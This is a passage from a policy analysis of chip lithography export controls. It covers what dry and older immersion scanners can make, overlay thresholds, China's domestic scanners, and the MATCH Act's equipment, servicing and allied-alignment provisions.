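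But most of this cost comes from the lack of EUV, which China has never been able to buy, and some comes from the shortage of memory. SMIC would need quadruple patterning with either a 2100i or a 1980Di. The 1.50 nm line denies it the 2100i's advantage over the 1980Di, which is 0.7 nm in DCO and 7 per cent in speed. If other sources contribute 2.4 nm, as in ASML's budget for the 7 nm node, on-product overlay would be about 2.6 nm with the newer machine and 2.9 nm with the older. A fab using the older machine has to recover the 0.3 nm difference by the methods above or accept a somewhat lower yield. The line therefore imposes a small cost compared with the lack of EUV, and the case for it as a deliberate tax is weaker than the overall figures suggest.

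That cost should rise at N+4, where Ahmad and Wagner expect SMIC to need quadruple patterning for M2, and probably for M1, with a smaller margin for error at each step. Every additional cut and via mask has to align with the rest, so a more accurate scanner would help more there than for the Kirin 9030. Huawei can put off some of that work by stacking, which adds transistors without tighter pitches and isn't subject to any scanner threshold.

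## What can dry scanners and the oldest immersion scanners still make?

A dry 193 nm scanner can print lines at a pitch of about 114 nm in one exposure, fine enough for 65 nm chips and for the 45 nm process that Intel once ran on such machines. The oldest immersion scanners can print the wiring of a 28 nm chip in one exposure and the wiring of a 14 nm chip in two. Neither group needs a licence under the Dutch and European scanner items, because the dry machines' resolution is too coarse and the oldest immersion machines' overlay error is too large to meet the thresholds for control. Both are also useful in fabs that make much more advanced chips, because many layers of those chips are coarse.

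### The dry machines on sale

ASML still offers nine dry models. Two use 193 nm light, five use 248 nm and two use 365 nm (i-line). The table gives the main 193 and 248 nm machines, with figures from ASML's product pages, including *TWINSCAN XT:1060K*, *TWINSCAN NXT:870B* and *TWINSCAN XT:860N*.

| Model | Wavelength | NA | Resolution | DCO | MMO | Wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXT:1470 | 193 nm | 0.70–0.93 | 57 nm | – | – | Over 300 |
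| XT:1460K | 193 nm | 0.65–0.93 | 57 nm | 3.5 nm | 5 nm | 205 |
| XT:1060K | 248 nm | Above 0.82 (inferred) | Below 110 nm (inferred) | 3.5 nm | 5 nm | 205 |
| NXT:870 | 248 nm | 0.55–0.80 | 110 nm | – | 7.5 nm | 330 |
| NXT:870B | 248 nm | – | As NXT:870 | – | As NXT:870 | 400 |
| XT:860N | 248 nm | 0.55–0.80 | 110 nm | – | 7.5 nm | 260 |
| XT:860M | 248 nm | 0.80 | 110 nm | 12 nm | – | 240 |

The values for the XT:1060K are inferred from ASML's description of its NA as the highest in the industry and from the 0.82 NA of Nikon's 248 nm scanners. Nikon also sells a 193 nm scanner, the S333F, with an NA of 0.92, an MMO of 4 nm and a speed of 300 wafers an hour.

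The i-line machines are far coarser. The XT:400M has an overlay of 20 nm. The XT:260 has a resolution of 400 nm and an overlay of 35 nm. Tom's Hardware describes it as a machine for packaging, and it prints the wiring that connects several finished chips in one package.

Because their MRF is too high, better overlay would not bring any of these machines under the scanner items.

### What a dry scanner can print

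ASML's 57 nm is a half-pitch, so the finest pitch is 114 nm. This corresponds to a k1 of 0.27, the same as for the best immersion machines. Reaching it requires polarised light, in which the electric fields of the waves all point the same way. Two beams that meet at a steep angle reinforce and cancel each other most strongly when their fields are parallel, which sharpens the lines. ASML's more cautious figure of 65 nm gives a pitch of 130 nm. A scanner that uses 248 nm light and has a resolution of 110 nm reaches a pitch of 220 nm.

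Double patterning halves these pitches in principle, to 57 nm for the best dry machines. Dai, Bencher and colleagues came close in *45nm and 32nm half-pitch patterning with 193nm dry lithography and double patterning* (2008). They used a dry scanner with an NA of 0.93 to print test patterns with a pitch of 64 nm (a half-pitch of 32 nm), which is finer than an immersion scanner can manage in one exposure. They did not make working chips, and their line widths varied by 2.5 nm at best.

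ASML had already tried to sell the idea. ASML (2006) introduced the dry XT:1450 partly as a machine for developing 32 nm processes by double patterning, and expected memory makers with regular patterns to be the main users. The trade journalist Levenson described the costs of using it at a half-pitch of 40 nm:

- The overlay was 4 nm if the wafer returned to the same chuck and 6 nm if it did not. Even 4 nm used up the whole 10 per cent tolerance for feature size in a 40 nm design, so transistor gates would still have needed a single exposure.
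- Two passes cut the output from 143 wafers an hour to about 70 finished layers. If the fab used only one chuck, each pass ran at 65 wafers an hour.
- Masks might have been cheaper. Two coarse masks hold the same number of features as one fine mask, and each is easier to make.

Today's dry machines have improved on the first two points. At a pitch of 80 nm, the spaces are 40 nm wide, so the 12 per cent tolerance in the 2013 industry roadmap allows an error of 4.8 nm. The XT:1460K's DCO of 3.5 nm is within that limit. The NXT:1470 could finish about 150 double-patterned layers an hour, although the fab would also have to etch and coat each wafer twice. By these figures, a fab with no immersion scanner could make the parallel wiring of a 28 nm chip, at a higher cost.

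With self-aligned patterning, the starting lines for the fins and lowest metal layer of SMIC's N+3 process have a pitch of about 130 nm, which a dry scanner can print. The finest lines on China's most advanced logic chips therefore do not strictly need an immersion scanner, though there is no sign that SMIC makes them without one.

It is unattractive for two reasons. First, a dry scanner controls the width of the starting lines less well, and errors in that width carry over into the final spacing. At a half-pitch of 65 nm, it works at a k1 of 0.31, while an immersion scanner works at an easier 0.45. Second, a dry scanner needs more exposures to print dense arrays of holes. If an immersion scanner prints such an array at a pitch of 100 nm, the same process on a dry scanner would reach only about 145 nm. An array at the 51 nm pitch of a 7 nm chip would then take nine dry exposures instead of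 four, each of which has to line up with the rest.

### The generations they led

Intel used dry scanners for its most critical layers longer than its competitors did. *A 45nm Logic Technology with High-k + Metal Gate Transistors* (Mistry, Allen and colleagues) gives the gate spacing for three generations of Intel's processes, and slides by Kuhn (2009) list the light sources.

| Intel node | Gate pitch | Leading machine |
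|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | – | 248 nm dry |
| 90 nm | 320 nm | 193 nm dry |
| 65 nm | 220 nm | 193 nm dry |
| 45 nm | 160 nm | 193 nm dry, with double patterning |
| 32 nm | – | 193 nm immersion |

Mistry and colleagues chose dry lithography for the 45 nm process to keep costs low. The tightest metal layers also had a pitch of 160 nm, which a dry scanner could easily print. Intel used the process in two fabs to make processors with up to four cores. Other companies could buy an immersion scanner, the XT:1700i, which ASML (2005) had launched for the same node.

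Fabs still run these older generations, mostly for chips that gain little from smaller transistors. In 2016, ASML introduced a version of its XT scanners for 200 mm wafers, an older and smaller size, because of growing demand from the car industry, industrial customers and makers of connected devices. Some owners bought it to replace ageing machines. GlobalSpec's *ASML Optics Datasheets for Lithography Equipment* includes many of those predecessors, such as the PAS 5500/1150C for 90 nm chips and the 850D for a resolution of 110 nm. ASML no longer lists either in its catalogue, so a buyer would have to look for a used one.

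### Immersion scanners above 2.40 nm

No immersion scanner in ASML's current catalogue is known to have a DCO above 2.40 nm. The least advanced, the NXT:1980Fi, belongs to the 1980 series, which ASML treats as needing an export licence. Immersion scanners with a DCO above the threshold are therefore sold mainly second-hand.

The second-to-last column estimates the overlay on product wafers. It combines each machine's own error with 2.4 nm from other sources, the amount that ASML's overlay budget for 7 nm chips implies.

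| Model | Year | NA | Single-machine overlay | On-product overlay (calculated) | Wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XT:1700i | 2005 | 1.20 | – | – | 122 |
| XT:1900i | 2007 | 1.35 | 4.6 nm | 5.2 nm | 131 |
| XT:1950i | By 2010 | 1.35 | 3.5 nm | 4.2 nm | – |
| NXT:1950i | 2008 | 1.35 | 2.5 nm | 3.5 nm | Over 200 |
| NXT:1965Ci | – | 1.35 | 2.5 nm | 3.5 nm | – |

The XT:1900i figures come from ASML (2007), which presents them as demonstrated performance, and the XT:1950i overlay comes from Levenson. ASML (2008) announced the NXT:1950i with an overlay of 2.5 nm. Raaijmakers later gave 3 nm and a lower speed for the same model, so ASML may have been optimistic.

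All of these machines meet the resolution criterion, even the XT:1700i, which has a smaller lens and an MRF of 40.2 nm. They differ in overlay, which limits the chips they can make. A 28 nm chip needs an on-product overlay of about 8 nm, which the XT:1900i easily achieves. A 14 nm chip needs roughly 5 nm, which the XT:1900i would narrowly miss and the XT:1950i would achieve. Like the 1965Ci, the NXT:1950i just meets the overlay budget for a 7 nm chip if each wafer always uses the same chuck.

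ASML claimed less at the time, recommending the NXT:1950i for double patterning in 32 and 22 nm processes. Later experience with multi-patterning, more than any change in the machine, makes 7 nm conceivable on it. The older XT models would also be slow. An XT:1900i exposes fewer than half as many wafers an hour as a 1980Di.

The supply of such machines is limited but not trivial. ASML had shipped more than 160 immersion scanners by February 2010, before any model with a DCO below 2.5 nm was on the market (ASML, 2010). Some have probably worn out, and others may no longer match their original specification. A dealer can't rely on the model name to tell whether a used scanner needs a licence, because ASML sells upgrades for NXT machines that could bring the overlay of an NXT:1950i below 2.40 nm.

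### Coarse layers in advanced chips

A leading-edge chip has its finest features only near the transistors. The wires in higher layers are wider and carry signals and power over longer distances. In Intel's 45 nm process, the first three metal layers had a pitch of 160 nm, the fourth 240 nm, the eighth 810 nm, and the ninth and last 30.5 micrometres. Based on resolution alone, a 248 nm scanner could have printed the fourth to eighth layers, and an i-line machine could have printed the ninth.

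Other coarse layers, such as implant layers, mark out areas rather than wires. In an implant layer, the resist covers some transistors while the fab fires atoms into the others to change their electrical behaviour. ASML recommends the 248 nm XT:1060K for implant layers and some metal and via layers in chips of the "2X nm" generation (20 to 29 nm) and beyond.

Chipmakers seldom publish how they divide a chip's layers between types of machine, but mask counts give a rough idea. Jones (2018), in *The Impact of EUV on the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, put a 7 nm process without EUV at 83 masks. In a later version, nine EUV exposures replaced 23 of the optical ones, all for contacts, vias and the finest metal. The remaining 60 optical masks include those for the fins, the gates and their cuts, which also need fine patterning. If 34 steps are critical, as Tom's Hardware counted, 49 of the 83 masks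 are candidates for dry machines.

This is an upper limit, because some middle layers are too fine for a dry lens. Sources also disagree about how layers are actually divided among scanner types. ASML writes that a chip may have one or two complicated layers printed with EUV and that older technology such as dry scanners can often print the rest. Tom's Hardware says that immersion scanners handle most patterning steps even on TSMC's 3 nm chips. ASML's sentence comes from a page that promotes dry machines, and its "one or two" is far below the 11 or 12 EUV layers that Jones expected at 5 nm. The dry share seems more likely to be somewhere under half than at either extreme, but no published count confirms this.

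Even the lower estimates matter for capacity. A fab that processes 60,000 wafers a month and runs its scanners at half their rated speed would need about 0.6 of a 1980Di for each immersion layer. Moving 20 of these layers to dry machines would free 12 immersion scanners for critical work and require about 11 NXT:1470s. Moving 49 layers, the upper limit, would free 29 immersion scanners.

Commercial fabs already print coarse layers on dry scanners because they cost less than immersion machines, so buying another dry scanner frees an immersion machine only if the fab has been using one for coarse layers. It is more certain that a fab unable to buy dry scanners would have fewer immersion machines left for multi-patterning, since it would have to use some for coarse layers.

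Coarse layers still have to align with fine ones, so ASML builds dry scanners with better overlay than their own resolution requires. As a rule of thumb, the overlay error can be up to a third of the feature size, or about 20 nm for a 65 nm feature. The NXT:1470 achieves an on-product overlay of 4.5 nm, which is 1 nm above the limit Shilov gives for a 7 nm process. The 870B uses the same platform as ASML's immersion scanners, partly so that layers from the different machines line up well.

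Flash memory depends even less on fine printing. Makers of 3D NAND etch deep holes through many of the stacked films at once, and according to Jones, deposition and etching drive the technology's progress rather than lithography. SemiAnalysis put lithography at 10 to 12 per cent of the process cost, a smaller share than in advanced logic or DRAM. ASML sells options that help its dry scanners handle the uneven surfaces and warped wafers that these stacks produce.

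NAND makers still use some immersion scanners. Graphien estimates that YMTC would lose memory capacity with a smaller lens aperture, which implies that some layers still use the full resolution of an immersion scanner. Dry machines can probably print most of the other layers.

### When the buyer matters

The scanner items depend only on the machine, so under them ASML could ship an NXT:1470 without a licence to a Chinese fab that makes 7 nm chips. The American rules on advanced-chip fabs and on Entity List companies can still cover a dry scanner, though the Entity List rule generally exempts exporters in the Netherlands and Japan.

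An American chipmaker selling a used dry scanner from its own fab has no such exemption. Nikon's dry scanners also need Japanese export authorisation. A bill in Congress names SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT and would cut them off from ASML's sales and servicing, according to Tom's Hardware.

### Chinese scanners on the same scale

In 2024, China's industry ministry included in an equipment list a domestic dry 193 nm scanner with a resolution of 65 nm and an overlay of 8 nm. The resolution matches the standard figure for ASML's dry machines. The overlay is more than twice the XT:1460K's if the ministry meant DCO, or 1.6 times if it meant MMO. The scanner could print the critical layers of a 65 nm chip, but it would be a poor choice for double patterning at a pitch of 80 nm, where an 8 nm error would change a 40 nm space by a fifth.

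Chinese immersion scanners took longer to develop. According to TechInsights' *SMEE's 193nm Immersion Tool*, a post in December 2023 suggested that the SSA800, a scanner from the state-backed company SMEE, was ready for use, but comments about it then disappeared from WeChat. The scanner was reportedly capable of 28 nm production. In September 2025, van Gerven (2025), in *SMIC tests domestically developed immersion tool*, relayed a Financial Times report that SMIC was testing an immersion scanner from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up. That machine was also meant for 28 nm chips, with 7 nm possible through multi-patterning. Most of its components were Chinese, but some came from abroad.

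A third company has since taken the lead. The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported in July 2026 that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion scanners. Reuters identified it as Shanghai Aishengna, founded in 2023 with about $1 billion in capital. Tom's Hardware names SMEE and Yuliangsheng as its shareholders and says the company is thought to have absorbed engineers from both.

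The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) calls this mass production, but the output is small. Aishengna planned about five machines for 2026 and 20 for 2027, according to Tom's Hardware, while ASML sold 131 immersion scanners in 2025. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported at the end of July that Aishengna had delivered its first five. SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT are the planned recipients and will use the first machines to test production lines rather than to make chips in volume.

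Aishengna has published no NA or overlay figures, but the 28 nm claim suggests that its scanner meets the resolution criterion, which requires an NA of at least 1.07. At a k1 of 0.27, printing an 80 nm pitch in one exposure requires an NA of about 1.3, and even a 90 nm pitch requires 1.16. The claim indicates little about overlay, since 28 nm production tolerates errors of several nanometres. Chinese media reports cited by All About Industries compare the machine with ASML's NXT:1950i of 2008. If the comparison holds for overlay too, the Chinese scanner has a DCO of 2.5 to 3 nm, and an identical machine built by ASML would need no licence under the Dutch item.

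Forecasts differ on how soon China can go beyond that. ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presents the July news as an embarrassment for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that had predicted a month earlier that commercial-scale Chinese immersion lithography would arrive in the mid-2030s. Five test machines are not commercial scale, so the forecast could still be right, though 20 machines in 2027 would make that less likely. @lithos_graphein rejects estimates that China will match the restricted scanners by 2030 and points to Nikon, which still can't get its immersion machines into advanced fabs even though they are as good as ASML's. That obstacle may be smaller in China, where SMIC and CXMT can't freely buy the best foreign machines and so have a strong reason to accept worse ones.

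## Would it be better to control every immersion scanner?

A rule covering every immersion scanner would be easier to apply and harder to evade than the overlay thresholds. By itself, it would change little for new machines, because no immersion scanner in ASML's current catalogue is known to have a DCO above 2.40 nm. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would go much further by having governments refuse almost all licences for China and by restricting the servicing of scanners already there. The bill was not law on 5 December 2026, but congressional leaders had reportedly agreed to put it in the annual defence bill.

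### Parameters, customers and countries

A government can draw the line by a machine's parameters, by the customer or fab, or by type of machine for a whole country.

| Basis of the control | What officials need to know | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Wavelength, numerical aperture, overlay | The maker adjusts the specification, or the owner improves the machine after export |
| Customer or fab | Who owns the fab and what it makes | The owner moves the machine, converts the fab or hides its links to a restricted company |
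| Machine type and country | Whether the scanner uses water, and where it is going | Dealers divert machines through other countries, and makers of older chips lose their supply |

Controls based on technical parameters require the exporter to know the least about the buyer, since the figures are on the machine's specification sheet. They work badly when a small change in a figure changes whether a machine needs a licence but not which chips it can make.

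A customer rule applies only to the fabs that worry governments. To enforce it, however, officials have to know what happens inside a Chinese factory for years after delivery. A company can also move machines from an unrestricted site to a restricted one, as SemiAnalysis warned in 2023.

Under a countrywide rule, it no longer matters which Chinese fab ends up with the machine. But a fab making 28 nm chips for cars loses access along with one making 7 nm AI processors. The rule also needs the cooperation of every country where such scanners are made or used, since a used machine from South Korea prints as well as a new one from the Netherlands.

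### What the MATCH Act would control

The act's full name is the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act. Representative Michael Baumgartner sponsored it in the House, and Senator Pete Ricketts introduced a Senate version on 13 April 2026 with co-sponsors from both parties. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* describes two mechanisms, one for types of equipment and one for particular companies.

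The equipment mechanism would replace the overlay threshold. The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), covers all DUV immersion machines "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) leaves out that phrase but still covers "all" such machines.

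Both bills would apply "countrywide controls" to this equipment. Anyone exporting it to China, moving it within China or servicing it there would need a licence, and officials would have a policy of refusing applications. The current Dutch rule already requires a licence to export a 1980Di, but it doesn't commit officials to refusing one.

The company mechanism covers any Chinese-owned fab that makes advanced chips, and every facility of SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong, Huawei and China's chip equipment makers. These buyers would lose access to any item that American law can reach, including dry scanners. The Senate bill extends this to companies with a joint venture, research agreement or similar arrangement with a listed firm. Read literally, the bill could include a foreign chipmaker that develops a process with a Chinese chip equipment maker.

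The countrywide controls exempt exports to a fab that already exists when the act becomes law, as long as a company based outside the countries of concern still owns and operates it. A Korean memory maker could therefore keep buying immersion scanners for its present Chinese plant. The plant would lose the exemption if it were sold to a Chinese company, and a new plant would not qualify. The exemption covers "exports" to these fabs but doesn't mention servicing. Congress presumably meant to allow servicing too, since otherwise a fab could buy a scanner that nobody may repair, but the text leaves room for doubt.

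### The 150 days

The Senate bill gives American officials a timetable for persuading the Netherlands, Japan and other supplier countries to adopt the same controls:

- Talks begin at once, and within 60 days officials list the equipment and facilities covered.
- Within 90 days they brief Congress on the talks.
- Within 150 days they apply the controls to American equipment and certify, country by country, whether each ally has matched them.
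- They can extend the certification deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the ally is taking concrete steps.

To certify that an ally has failed, officials must also state that they have exhausted diplomacy and that further delay would materially undermine national security. The Commerce Department must then extend American controls to that country's machines, though the bill sets no deadline. The department can claim jurisdiction over a whole scanner because it contains American parts or ordinary chips, or it can restrict the use of an essential American component. If the ally later adopts equivalent controls, the department may withdraw its own.

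In 2024 the Netherlands took back licensing of scanners between 1.50 and 2.40 nm just by listing them. This time, the Dutch government would have to list the machines and also refuse the licence applications.

One clause of the Senate bill requires an ally to control "all semiconductor manufacturing equipment", whereas the other clauses refer only to covered equipment. The broader wording is probably a drafting mistake, but read literally, it would include every dry scanner.

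The waiting period gives Chinese buyers time to stockpile. At the 2024 rate of about 90 immersion scanners a year, ASML would ship 37 in 150 days and 59 in 240 days. Officials who want the extension have to report what they have done to prevent stockpiling.

### Would a chipmaker elsewhere be indifferent?

The list in the bill is a minimum. Officials would also have to look for other equipment that China cannot make well enough or in large enough numbers, and the Senate bill defines both conditions.

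To judge quality, officials have to imagine a maker of advanced chips, based outside China and the other countries of concern, choosing a tool for mass production. They weigh cost, throughput, reliability, precision and any other relevant factors. China's tool counts as comparable only if that chipmaker would prefer it to the market leader's tool or be indifferent between the two. To meet the quantity test, production has to cover 75 per cent of current demand from all the countries of concern.

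This is a very demanding standard. By one lithographer's account, Nikon can't get its immersion scanners into advanced fabs even though they are as good as ASML's. If so, chipmakers are not indifferent between the two, and a Chinese machine of the same quality would also fail the standard. Chipmakers might also avoid Chinese tools for political reasons, and the phrase "any other relevant factors" seems to let officials count those reasons. The quantity condition is easier to check. Three quarters of 90 immersion scanners a year is about 68, and the Shanghai company Aishengna plans to make 20 in 2027.

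The test measures whether a Chinese tool can compete on the world market, but SMIC may accept a machine that TSMC would reject. A control could therefore remain long after Chinese fabs had stopped needing the foreign tool. Supporters could answer that the control still puts those fabs at a disadvantage for as long as the Chinese tool is worse.

The test makes no difference for immersion scanners, because the bill names them and provides no way to remove them from its list. It matters more for dry scanners. The domestic dry machine that China's industry ministry listed in 2024 has an overlay of 8 nm, so a leading chipmaker would hardly be indifferent between it and one of ASML's. Officials applying the test could therefore add ASML's dry 193 nm scanners, which the resolution criterion has always left out.

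### Three texts and a defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee softened the bill before approving it. The committee started from the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

| | House bill as introduced | House committee text | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanners covered | All | Those that meet the resolution test | All |
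| Policy on exports to China | Denial | Presumption of denial | Denial |
| Policy on servicing | Denial | Licence required | Denial |
| Time for allies | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 | 150 days, plus up to 90 |
| Expiry | After 5 years | After 5 years | None |

The committee text no longer names immersion scanners. It refers to the American codes 3B001 and 3B993.f.1, and requires officials to ignore the parameters in 3B993.f.1.b.2. The corresponding paragraph in 3B001 sets the overlay limits, so this almost certainly removes an overlay test. If so, the committee text covers nearly the same machines by keeping one parameter and deleting the other. A scanner with its aperture locked below 1.07 might fall outside this version, but would still be an immersion machine under the Senate bill.

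The committee text is ambiguous about servicing. It requires a licence without directing officials to refuse applications, but a later clause requires them to certify that they review servicing applications "under the same standard", which may mean the presumption of denial that applies to exports. The text also no longer names Hua Hong or Huawei, and it covers SMIC, CXMT and YMTC only where American end-use or end-user rules already restricted them on 1 January 2026.

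The committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). It had first adopted another amendment by voice vote, so the approved bill may differ in places from the substitute.

Supporters then turned to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Unnamed sources said in July that a package of amendments to the Senate's version would include the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips, according to an article reproduced in *Tech* (2026) by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. The House passed its own version on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026).

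Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December, according to a Politico story quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that leaders of both chambers had already agreed. Congress was expected to release the combined text within days. It was also expected to vote before the holiday recess, according to 葉 (2026) in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*.

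Until that text appears, nobody outside the negotiations can tell which version of the scanner clause it contains. 葉 and Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) both report that allies would get 150 days. That matches the Senate bill and not the House committee's, but either report may be repeating the original proposal.

### What a complete control would gain

The technical argument for dropping the overlay threshold is strong, because the threshold does little to determine which chips a fab can make. Scanners just above and just below the 1.50 nm line produce almost the same patterns, and SMIC reportedly made its 7 nm chips on the 1980 series, which did not need a licence under the first Dutch rule.

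A threshold also gives manufacturers a reason to build a machine that just misses it. Graphien predicted a software-limited 1980Di of this kind, though ASML is not known to have sold one. A rule covering all immersion scanners would prevent this, because no software setting can turn an immersion scanner into a dry one.

Neither argument shows that scanners reach China because of the present thresholds. The Dutch government could already stop new sales of the 1980Di by refusing licence applications, without changing the thresholds. The MATCH Act would mainly take away this choice. FDD Action (2026), an American advocacy group, argues for this as a way to close the gap between American and allied restrictions.

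China already has about 350 immersion scanners, many times what a large advanced fab needs, so a sales ban wouldn't stop advanced production, at least while those machines keep running. It would slow the growth of Chinese production and force fabs to choose which chips get the scanners. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, says in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that without these tools China can't make its own chips and probably won't be able to for years, but this doesn't account for the scanners it already has.

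### The dispute over servicing

That condition makes servicing the most powerful part of the bill. A limit on new sales would not affect the 350 scanners already installed, but the Senate bill would stop foreign servicing of nearly all of them, except those in exempt foreign-owned fabs. The bill defines servicing to include installation, repair, calibration, remote diagnosis, software updates, training and advice on good maintenance.

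Nobody has published a good estimate of how quickly the machines would deteriorate. If, for illustration, their availability fell from 97 to 80 per cent, the fleet would lose as much output as if about 60 scanners were removed. Overlay would probably drift too. Chinese fabs would fill part of the gap with grey-market parts and their own engineering.

But foreign companies and governments would no longer be able to monitor the machines. A customer who depends on ASML's engineers can't easily move a machine to another site or remove a software limit without ASML noticing. If the engineers leave, the customer has less to lose by doing either, and ASML has no way of finding out.

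How much ASML's service visits reveal depends on the fab. It is already well known what SMIC's most advanced plants make, so watching the scanners there adds little, and supporters of the controls can fairly argue that keeping those scanners in poor repair matters more than observing them. At a plant that makes only older chips, a service visit may be the best chance of discovering that the owner has started making newer ones or sent a machine elsewhere. A policy of denial would give up that chance, but the House committee's approach could preserve some of it if officials were free to license basic maintenance on condition that ASML reports what it finds.

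### Objections from ASML and the Dutch government

ASML has called the bill a bad idea that would speed up China's own toolmaking, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). The Dutch parliament warned Congress in a letter that Washington could undermine the technological advantage it wants to protect, as summarised in The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

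China's effort to build its own scanners predates the MATCH Act. Aishengna dates from 2023, when Chinese fabs could still buy the 1980Di. But those fabs have kept buying ASML's machines in large numbers, which suggests that they prefer them. A complete ban would give a domestic maker the whole Chinese market, and with it the revenue and production experience that a new toolmaker lacks. The effect would take years, because 20 machines in 2027 can't replace 90. The ban would therefore create a shortage in the late 2020s and a stronger Chinese competitor later, and no published estimate quantifies either effect.

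JPMorgan expects the bill to cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 per cent, 葉 reports. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of sales are at risk, which looks more like an upper limit. China provides about 20 per cent of ASML's sales this year. If that share were the same in 2028, JPMorgan's figure would mean that ASML keeps half of its Chinese sales or replaces that half elsewhere.

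**Older chips.** Fabs use immersion scanners for 28 nm chips as well as for 7 nm, and many of the 1980 series machines in China make older products. A countrywide ban would stop Chinese-owned fabs from expanding that production, and a servicing ban could reduce what they already make. This would affect buyers of cars and appliances in other countries if they depend on Chinese chips. The exemption for foreign-owned fabs protects part of the supply, and unlisted companies could still buy dry scanners for 65 nm and older chips unless officials extended the list. The size of the remaining shortfall is unknown. Some American legislators may welcome the shortfall because it would limit China's share of the market for older chips, but that is a different aim from restricting advanced chips.

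**Sovereignty.** "The Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it," the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November, according to Xinhua. His priority was to get the act out of the defence bill. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Dutch government had already told Politico that the bill's reach over ASML's sales was unacceptable between partners. *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026) also reports a complaint about harm to European industry. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, wants allies to settle export controls by consultation.

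The bill's sponsors can reply that it puts diplomacy first, since the Senate text calls an agreement with positive incentives the best and most sustainable path. It also accepts any allied policy with "the same practical effect", so the Netherlands could keep a licence rule that names no country and refuse Chinese applications under it. This flexibility addresses a legal difficulty better than the political one. The political objection would remain even if the control were technically perfect, because an ally that must reach a prescribed result within 150 days, or have it imposed, is not really being consulted.

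葉 writes that a senior European official told reporters the White House had described the bill to the EU as an initiative of Congress alone.

### Could better thresholds do the same job?

Governments could keep a parameter rule and fix its worst faults. Moving the 1.50 nm line would achieve little, since scanners on both sides of it already need a licence, but raising the 2.40 nm limit would have more effect.

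American rules target logic chips of the 16/14 nm generation and below, and a 14 nm chip needs an on-product overlay of roughly 5 nm. If other sources of error contribute 2.4 nm, the scanner can contribute about 4.4 nm. A DCO limit at that value would at least follow from the stated target. It would cover every ASML immersion model with a published overlay except the XT:1900i of 2007, at 4.6 nm. To avoid the limit, a manufacturer would have to sell a scanner barely good enough for 14 nm. However, the 5 nm figure comes from a rule of thumb, and a patient fab can get better overlay than the scanner's specified value.

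Defining DCO as the best value the hardware can reach would prevent software limits from exempting a scanner, whatever the threshold, without controlling scanners whose hardware is too inaccurate to meet that threshold.

A limit on **throughput** would address something that an overlay limit misses, which is the extra scanner time that multi-patterning takes. If a rule held unlicensed immersion scanners to half the 1980Di's speed, a large advanced fab would need about 20 more of them for its critical layers. That would be expensive but would not stop the fab, and makers of older chips would have to use the same slower scanners. The rule would also have to specify the number of fields and the amount of light per wafer, since both affect throughput. Because a manufacturer can slow a scanner with software, the rule would also bring back the problem of restrictions that an owner can remove.

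Adding **matched-machine overlay** (MMO) would change even less, because it ranks scanners in the same order as DCO. It would help only if a manufacturer deliberately specified a scanner to fail the DCO test, because the manufacturer would then have to degrade both figures to avoid the licence requirement.
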